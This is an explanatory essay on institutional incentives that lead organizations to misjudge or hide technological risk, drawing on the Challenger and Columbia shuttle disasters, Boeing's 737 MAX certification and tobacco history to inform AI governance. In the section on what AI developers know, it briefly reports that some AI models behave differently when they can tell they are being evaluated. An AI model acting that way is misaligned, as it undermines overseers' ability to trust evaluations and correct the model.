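# Institutional incentives that discourage honest assessment of technological risk, and whether AI governance must address them

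## How institutions come to misjudge or hide technological risk

Most information about the dangers of an aircraft, a reactor or an AI model comes from the organization that builds or operates it. Its engineers run the tests, keep the records and are the first to notice odd results. But that organization loses money, time or standing when they find a serious problem. Honest risk assessment, which means estimating danger from the evidence regardless of who gains or loses, can therefore hurt the people best placed to do it.

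Economists, political scientists and historians have studied how institutions misjudge or hide technological risk in industries from railroads to cigarettes. The problem now matters for AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules that are supposed to keep AI systems safe. A few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold most of the evidence about what those models can do.

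### Error, ignorance, silence and deception

An organization that gives no warning, or the wrong one, may have misjudged the risk rather than hidden it. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had nothing to gain from underestimating the risk of the program he released in 1988 to count the machines on the internet. The program copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

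Other people never investigate the risk at all. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) attributes the thousands of birth defects and deaths that followed the sale of the drug thalidomide to weak standards for testing drugs before release. From outside, a failure to investigate resembles honest error, because nobody inside the institution knows about the risk either. Sometimes the failure is strategic ignorance, a deliberate choice not to investigate a risk because knowing about it would create costs or duties.

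An organization is silent when someone inside it has a finding about a risk but the organization does not disclose it to anyone outside, such as a regulator, a customer or the public. Deception leaves outsiders believing something that the organization's own evidence contradicts. An organization can deceive without lying, by selecting only true good news to report. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, and found about two-thirds of them overwhelmingly positive. This looks like selective reporting, but a positive filing is misleading only if the company left out bad news, and the filings alone cannot show whether it did.

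These conditions are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Better science corrects honest error, while a refusal to look calls for a duty to test or an outside tester. Disclosure rules help against silence, as does protection for whistleblowers, the insiders who report danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Disclosure rules do much less against deception, because the organization writes the disclosure and someone else still has to check it. Real cases also move from one condition to another. In the normalization of deviance, people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster, and an honest misreading becomes something closer to a refusal to look.

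### Where the pressure comes from

Inside the firm, the pressure comes mostly from schedules, costs and rivals. This production pressure penalizes whoever reports a danger. A test engineer who asks for another month of trials is asking colleagues to miss a launch date, and they may talk the engineer out of it without any bad intent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, observes that a developer which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. But much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people outside the company.

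Regulators could correct for this if they knew as much as the firms do, but usually they don't. In this situation, called information asymmetry, the developer knows things about a system's risks that regulators, operators and the public do not. An operator is an organization that uses a system in its own service, such as a hospital or a utility, often without having built it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) rates information asymmetry as likely to hold for frontier AI, partly because some of what developers know is tacit and hard to convey even under a legal duty to share it. Regulators can't easily close the gap by hiring, either. A policy brief by von Knebel for the Canadian AI institute Mila notes that they struggle to recruit specialists whom private companies pay more.

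Some agencies formalize their reliance on industry expertise through delegated oversight, in which a regulator lets a company, or people the company pays, do part of the safety checking. There is a decent case for this. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that AI companies buy regulatory services from competing private regulators, which the government would oversee. Officials might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and would draw on more sources of data and expertise. The article acknowledges, however, that private regulators may join the companies that pay them in cheating on the government's goals.

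Critics call the worst outcome regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). *Law Proofing the Future* lists rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources as the conditions that make capture more likely, and counts AI among the prime examples. Stigler's model was about established firms that use strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later scholars extended the term to cover the opposite failure, which matters more for safety, where the rules are too weak or nobody enforces them.

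In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. This excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry's help and heavy lobbying that ends in a good rule. Wei and colleagues stress that regulators need some industry participation for its expertise. Two of the routes to capture they describe are especially relevant here. In "information capture", firms shape what policymakers know by setting the agenda, withholding or selecting facts, or flooding an agency with material. Firms can also influence private auditors and standards bodies when regulators delegate oversight to them.

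Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society, but none from the AI companies. Fifteen brought up the AI industry's agenda-setting, and nine brought up its management of information. These counts reflect what informed observers worry about and don't measure how often it happens.

A government may want a technology to succeed, for the sake of growth, military strength or prestige, while also being responsible for regulating it. Wei and colleagues mention agencies with a dual mandate that end up fulfilling only half of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments increasingly treat AI development as a matter of economic and strategic importance, and may be reluctant to slow it if they think other countries are not taking comparable precautions. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles about AI regulation and found that "national interest"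 was among the justifications that appeared most often alongside the industry's attempts at influence. Political pressure that arises without any industry influence is not capture by the two-part test, but it can distort a risk assessment just as much, and rules against lobbying would not prevent it.

### What the pressure does to information

Policymakers can only respond to the risk information that reaches them, so it matters at which stages a firm can interfere with it. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall (2025) drew on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to sort such interference into four kinds. Their premise is that firms developing general-purpose AI often control how others learn of its risks, and may have incentives to "preclude, conceal, or distort" that information. In a study that California's governor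 requested, Bommasani and colleagues assembled a record of the tobacco industry that contains an example of each kind.

Firms can interfere first with information generation, by influencing what research people do and how they do it. Tobacco companies supported research organizations that would call for more studies, which made a question with a fairly clear answer look like an open controversy. Firms can next interfere with information visibility, by controlling what people inside and outside the firm see. The tobacco companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, and they kept it secret until litigation revealed it.

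Firms also try to weaken the credibility of evidence that is already public, since evidence does little if people distrust it. "Doubt is our product," one tobacco executive explained, because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. The last category is avoiding or limiting any acknowledgment of the risk. When the US government first required a health warning on cigarette packs, in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". They also fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The categories overlap somewhat. In 1954, the same year that an American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, which fit equally well under credibility or acknowledgment.

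Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary but insufficient. Tobacco companies distorted public understanding even of evidence that was already available, so someone independent has to verify an industry's claims about itself, an approach they summarize as "trust but verify". They say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. Many AI companies have called for transparency and have published frameworks that commit them to safety measures at certain thresholds.

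Another, less comforting difference is how much outside researchers depend on the industry. The early studies that tied smoking to lung cancer came from outside the tobacco industry, and their researchers needed patients and death records, which no cigarette company controlled. Researchers studying a frontier AI model often need things that only its developer has.

### What AI developers know and outsiders do not

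According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data they used to train a model, what safety problems came up during development, and how the model did on internal evaluations, but they keep much of this private. The training data alone can matter a good deal, since researchers have shown that filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so outside researchers may be studying outdated models. Most cannot build their own for comparison, because doing so costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

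Companies have legitimate reasons for such secrecy, which protects their intellectual property and their lead over rivals and can withhold details that would help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these reasons but note that nondisclosure can also conceal bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. An unpublished test result is therefore weak evidence of a cover-up. Developers also cannot always predict what a model will do after training, and some models behave differently when they can tell that they are being evaluated. This makes honest error more plausible for AI companies than it was for cigarette companies by the 1960s, and concealment harder to recognize.

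The gap has the most serious consequences in critical infrastructure, which includes systems such as power, water, hospitals and transport whose failure would endanger public health, safety or the economy. According to Bengio and colleagues, a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, and a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. A hospital that runs such an application may know less about the model's weaknesses than the regulator, which knows less than the developer.

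### Telling an incentive from a mistake

The fact that someone gained from a statement does not establish why they made it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warned against this inference after a financial crisis and an oil spill in which commentators across the political spectrum had seen capture. They think people misdiagnose capture very commonly. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the end of the new federal railroad commission, because such a body would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it contains only one interested man's prediction.

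Their own definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires a consistent or repeated pattern that comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". That is a demanding standard, and it is hard to measure a pattern against the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the statutes a legislature has passed could be used to define the public interest, and regrets that nobody has agreed on the warning signs of capture. The coding exercise by Birhane and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. Two annotators read each of the 100 articles with a shared codebook. At first they picked exactly the same mechanisms of capture in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they had to settle the labels by discussion.

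Showing that an incentive shaped a particular risk assessment is a narrower task, and it does not require proof of intent, because people can sincerely come to believe what suits their employer. The strongest evidence is a conflict between what an organization was told internally and what it said publicly. By Bommasani and colleagues' figures, researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a booklet that played down climate risk, six months after an engineer had warned its own task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Ignorance cannot explain such a gap, because the organization already had the better estimate. One would still want to know whether the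 people who wrote the booklet had heard the briefing, since information in one office of a large organization may not reach another.

Where no such pair of records exists, the direction and timing of errors can help. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate risk and sometimes understate it. Suspicion is reasonable if an organization's estimates repeatedly understate risk, or if a risk figure improves just before a deadline with no new data. These patterns aren't proof, because a whole profession can share an optimism that has nothing to do with money. Investigators can get better evidence of the cause by asking the same question of people with different stakes in the answer, or by changing who pays the assessor, and checking whether the answer changes.

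Failure to look for a risk is the hardest failure to attribute to an incentive, because it leaves no inconvenient finding in the files. It can leave records of decisions, such as a manager refusing a test that an engineer proposed, or a study losing its budget after the first bad result. Outsiders seldom see these records until an accident, a lawsuit or a whistleblower exposes them.

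## The space shuttle: engineers' and managers' estimates of failure

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger made records of this kind public. NASA, the US space agency, launched the shuttle on the cold morning of January 28, 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. President Reagan appointed a commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The commission questioned the engineers and managers who had argued about the launch the night before, and collected memos about the faulty part going back to 1977.

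### The seal and the cold

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, when a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap at the first ring by as much as 0.029 inches in about six-tenths of a second. The squashed rubber had to spring back quickly enough to keep the gap sealed, or burning gas would escape through it.

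Rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold, and an O-ring at 75°F recovers its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F. In Thiokol's 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. On the morning of Challenger's launch, the air was at 36°F and the coldest part of the joint that failed was at about 28°F. Smoke came out of that joint less than a second after ignition.

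Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called Thiokol's position on the joint's design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo, but the design did not change. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. After it burned one on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they began to calculate how much damage a ring could take. By 1984 they were accepting a predicted worst case of 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory.

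On a flight in April 1985, a ring in a similar joint at the booster's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, but the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president that the same failure in a joint between segments would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, whose members soon complained that other departments were delaying their work. In December the company asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had solved it. When Rogers asked why, the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items off the list.

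### The night before the launch

On January 27 Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature might fall to about 20°F overnight, and they asked for a telephone conference with NASA. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended on the call against launching unless the rings were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any had flown. On that flight, in January 1985, gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left soot that Boisjoly described as jet black.

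NASA's managers challenged the reasoning. Someone on the line observed that another flight had shown soot at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the whole explanation. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April to meet it.

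Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went over their sketches and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend launching without polling the engineers. When a Thiokol vice president read the recommendation to NASA, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

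Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." No shuttle had flown with O-rings below 53°F, so Thiokol could not show whether the joint would hold or fail at 28°F. Because the burden of proof had been reversed, this lack of evidence allowed a launch that it would normally have stopped.

The managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission got better evidence from the existing files by including the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in these joints, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Nobody at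 NASA or Thiokol had made this comparison, not even the engineers who opposed the launch and whose case it would have supported, so this part of the failure looks like honest error.

Thiokol's reversal is harder to excuse. The Rogers Commission concluded that the company's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Marshall's managers did not pass the argument on to the officials who would decide on the launch. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known, though he said this with hindsight. No safety engineer could have told him either, because, as the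 commission noted, nobody had thought to invite one to the conference.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

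If *p* is the chance of a loss on each flight, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shuttle flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster, so the estimates can be compared with what happened.

| Estimated risk per flight | Expected losses in 100 flights | Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
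| 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | about 1 in 1.1 million |

The shuttle's actual failure rate was 1 in 68 flights. Two accidents are too few to determine the underlying risk precisely, and they are statistically compatible with any risk from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550. The engineers' estimate is within that range, while the managers' estimate is far outside it.

NASA could have recognized the risk before Challenger. A range safety officer had reviewed the record of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether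 they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

Engineers also disagreed with one another. For the shuttle's main engines alone, NASA's managers again put the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the company that made the engines put it at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. People with less stake in selling the engine or the program gave higher estimates, as one would expect if their stakes had shaped their answers. But these estimates came from a few informal conversations, and the groups also differed in what they knew.

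Feynman offered two possible explanations for the managers' estimate and did not choose between them. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate, in which case they were hardly communicating with their own engineers.

### Did the managers gamble?

The commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time", and Feynman called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". On this view, managers saw the danger and bet that it would not cause an accident. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the commission's own, slightly looser finding as that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and the launch would be a deliberate gamble only if they knew.

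In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the gambling account and proposed the normalization of deviance instead. Each time the shuttle returned safely with a scorched ring, engineers and managers widened the range of damage they considered acceptable, and the next review started from the new limit. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that apparent violations of NASA's rules had followed them, and that nobody involved thought they were playing Russian roulette. She also blamed a lack of communication between the agency's layers, which she called "structural secrecy", according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

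The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) endorses Vaughan's view. It argues that someone playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and each decision seemed correct. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this argument, so it is not independent support.

For the years before 1986, the evidence mostly favors Vaughan. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters, listing every known case of damage to the rings and concluding that it was safe to keep flying. They are unlikely to have compiled that list if they were hiding a gamble. Boisjoly himself testified that test results had made him comfortable about flying in normal temperatures. Feynman wrote that officials "fooled themselves into thinking they had such understanding and confidence", which is much closer to Vaughan's view than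 his remark about roulette is.

Her account fits less well at two points. First, NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but officials at that level apparently never learned of this one. Second, the decision on the last night was not gradual. Engineers said plainly that the cold was outside all experience with the joint, and managers overruled them within hours, with an important customer waiting. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts, and they may well have believed the answer they reached, but an incentive could still have influenced them.

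The dispute matters for reform because heavier penalties might deter a manager who knows that a launch is risky, but would do little to deter one who thinks it is safe. Incentives can still affect the second manager indirectly, by determining which doubts get time and money. Feynman found an example in the engines' turbine blades. The original rule allowed a part to run for half as long as two test samples had survived. After cracks appeared at 1,375 seconds, NASA set the limit at that full time, and later argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Feynman concluded that, to keep up with the launch schedule, people altered the criteria "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments".

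Feynman found one part of the program where standards had not slipped. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, treating any error as serious and tracing its origin. The software teams worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, and managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money. The comparison is imperfect because software is easier to test on the ground than a booster, but it suggests that an independent checker can maintain a standard under production pressure.

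### Columbia and the reforms after 1986

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers asked for satellite or ground-based images of the damage, but NASA refused, according to bad.technology's *Columbia Breaks Apart on Re-entry After NASA Managers Dismiss Engineers' Foam Strike*.

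The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had gradually come to accept foam strikes, as it had accepted O-ring damage before Challenger. The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit it, but the part of the tank that shed the foam that struck Columbia had lost foam on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. Staff came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers gave the event a lower classification than earlier ones, then postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight. One of the reforms made after Challenger may have contributed to this acceptance. NASA had begun to label familiar problems "in-family" so that unfamiliar ones would get more attention, and foam became one of the familiar ones. The board found no series of increasingly worried memos like those about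 the O-rings, which makes the years before Columbia a clearer case of normalization than the years before Challenger.

After the earlier disaster, NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint and preparing to fly again. It also moved control of the program to headquarters and created a safety office there. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that this office never received the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director. Over the following decade, the program's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power, and NASA cut staff and handed more work to contractors, including some safety oversight. By 2003, NASA was again under schedule pressure, this time to finish the International Space Station, and safety staff were again failing to speak up.

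A run of successes made the decline hard to see. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, and in September 2001 a senior NASA official testified that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. The safe flights were weak evidence for that, because even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 87 successes in a row would have been about 42%.

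The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed not only NASA but also the White House and Congress, which had approved ambitious plans and then limited the money for them. It also warned that the vigilance that followed the loss of Columbia would "inevitably dissipate over time", as it had after Challenger.

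## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

NASA both flew the space shuttle and decided whether it was safe to fly, whereas a manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner design in the United States until a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies it. But the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the checking, and it delegated most of that work to Boeing before certifying the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019.

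The main source on what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's strongest evidence is Boeing's own emails and meeting records, and the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation authorities criticized the certification on several of the same points.

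### Software that trusted one sensor

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing thought it had no time to design a new plane in response. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, a 1960s design that sits so low that the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Boeing's engineers had to mount the new engines further forward and higher. This made the nose tend to rise even further when the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), which could lead to a stall. In one test maneuver, the control column also failed to resist the pilot's pull as smoothly as FAA rules required.

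Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose measured a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

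Boeing accepted this design because it expected the pilots to catch any malfunction. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a failure within four seconds. If they do, a bad reading is a nuisance they can deal with by cutting power to the stabilizer. But in a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers recorded this in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and Boeing answered that no rule required it to share those documents.

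MCAS also became more powerful during development. Dominic Gates and Mike Baker reported in the *Seattle Times* in 2019 that the first version acted only when a second type of sensor also measured strong forces on the plane. It could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Test flights then revealed handling problems at low speed, where those forces are absent. On March 30, 2016, the program's leaders approved a version that worked at low speed without the force measurement and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time.

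Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a component failed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, later told congressional staff that when he approved the change, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He said he also did not know about the 10-second test and had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

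Some of those engineers had noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After MCAS worked against the pilot on a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that a pilot who kept countering MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position. Something close to this happened on both fatal flights. Lion Air's pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

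The first crash had other causes besides the software. Bellamy (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators listed 89 findings, including a misaligned sensor and gaps in pilots' reporting and training. On the plane's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log. Even so, Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the software's reliance on one sensor was a contributing factor. Maintenance errors are common enough that aircraft should be designed to withstand them.

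### The cost of calling it new

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to move to the MAX without training in a simulator, which is expensive and takes pilots away from flying. Boeing made this a design objective, with a target of no more than 16 hours of computer-based lessons. In a December 2011 contract, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders by early 2017 and options on 191 more, so this clause alone could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

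MCAS threatened that objective. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call it. The company's tracking database listed the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". According to the minutes, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name inside Boeing but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusted the stabilizer.

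Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. This may well be true. MCAS is also technically part of the Speed Trim system. The international panel found that the FAA knew of MCAS, but the information had reached separate groups in fragments, so nobody there could easily see what it implied.

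Pilots knew even less about MCAS. Within hours of the approval of its more powerful version in March 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified that the company wanted manuals to contain only what pilots needed. That is a reasonable principle, but according to the records from 2013, Boeing played down MCAS because of cost.

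The training objective also affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training. When colleagues raised the possibility of such training in March 2017, Forkner wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He talked at least one airline out of it and boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

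The Department of Justice (2021) concluded that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on pilot training. One of them, Forkner, discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS now operated at low speed, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The department said the conspiracy to mislead the FAA lasted from around that month until December 2018. Boeing accepted responsibility for the pilots' conduct, but in 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

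The case therefore involves honest error and silence as well as alleged deception. Teal apparently did not know what he was approving, while others knew about the slow test pilot and saw no duty to report it. Boeing's objective throughout was to avoid a training requirement, as it had promised its customers, and a fuller description of MCAS risked triggering one.

### How Boeing certified its own plane

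US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a program it created in 2005, the FAA authorizes companies to set up units of employees who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, called authorized representatives.

Certification starts from a plan that lists the tasks and who will approve each one. The manufacturer's engineers run tests and analyses to show that the design meets the rules. FAA engineers decide whether the evidence is good enough for the tasks the agency has retained, and authorized representatives decide for the tasks it has delegated. The FAA is then supposed to review the representatives' work according to risk before it issues a certificate. The delegation program was meant to free the agency's engineers to concentrate on designs that were new or critical to safety.

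In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents that covered MCAS, but later delegated those too. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to an older system probably contributed to this decision, because officials had less reason to keep control of something that looked familiar. The inspector general found that the FAA had not emphasized MCAS because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would rarely activate.

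Boeing paid and supervised the authorized representatives. Before 2005, the FAA appointed such people individually. Many also worked for manufacturers, but each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the new program, Boeing chose them, and its managers handled most communication with the FAA. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that representatives once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. He thought this check had disappeared.

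In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee documented four cases in which representatives knew something important about the MAX and apparently did not tell the FAA. One had agreed to the plan for describing MCAS, and at least four knew about the 10-second test. Another knew that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and agreed to postpone the repair for three years. Not all of these failures to tell the FAA broke a rule, because representatives had no general duty to pass on concerns.

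The FAA could hardly have found such problems by itself. Its office for Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 representatives. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns, although 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety issues. Only a quarter of the staff responded, and dissatisfied employees may have been more likely to do so.

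Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA did not delegate the decision on pilot training, but the group that made it relied on what Boeing's pilots said about MCAS. The agency also faced pressure on decisions it kept for itself. At least 18 FAA officials and specialists objected that debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable, and FAA managers certified the plane anyway. The committee called the agency's conduct regulatory capture. Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and their motive is less clear from the records than their decision. But the committee found no persuasive written answer to the objections.

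### Between the crashes

On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned pilots about faulty sensor readings and told them how to respond. FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft but deleted the reference. Boeing had also left MCAS out of a bulletin the day before. It explained the system to airlines only on November 10, after some had asked.

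In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. That month Boeing also admitted to the agency that it had not repeated its failure analyses after making MCAS more powerful. The FAA did not find that Boeing had broken any rule, and it let the planes fly while the company worked on new software. Officials may have thought they had time, since 15 crashes over several decades would mean one every few years, but the second crash came three months after the estimate.

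The FAA said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. As on the night before Challenger's launch, officials treated a lack of proof of danger as permission to continue. Their interim remedy relied on pilots to recognize the problem and respond correctly, an assumption that had failed in Indonesia. Ethiopia's early findings indicated that the pilots of flight 302 did cut power to the stabilizer but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying, and that power later came back on. Ethiopia's final report, in 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS, while US and French investigators thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's performance.

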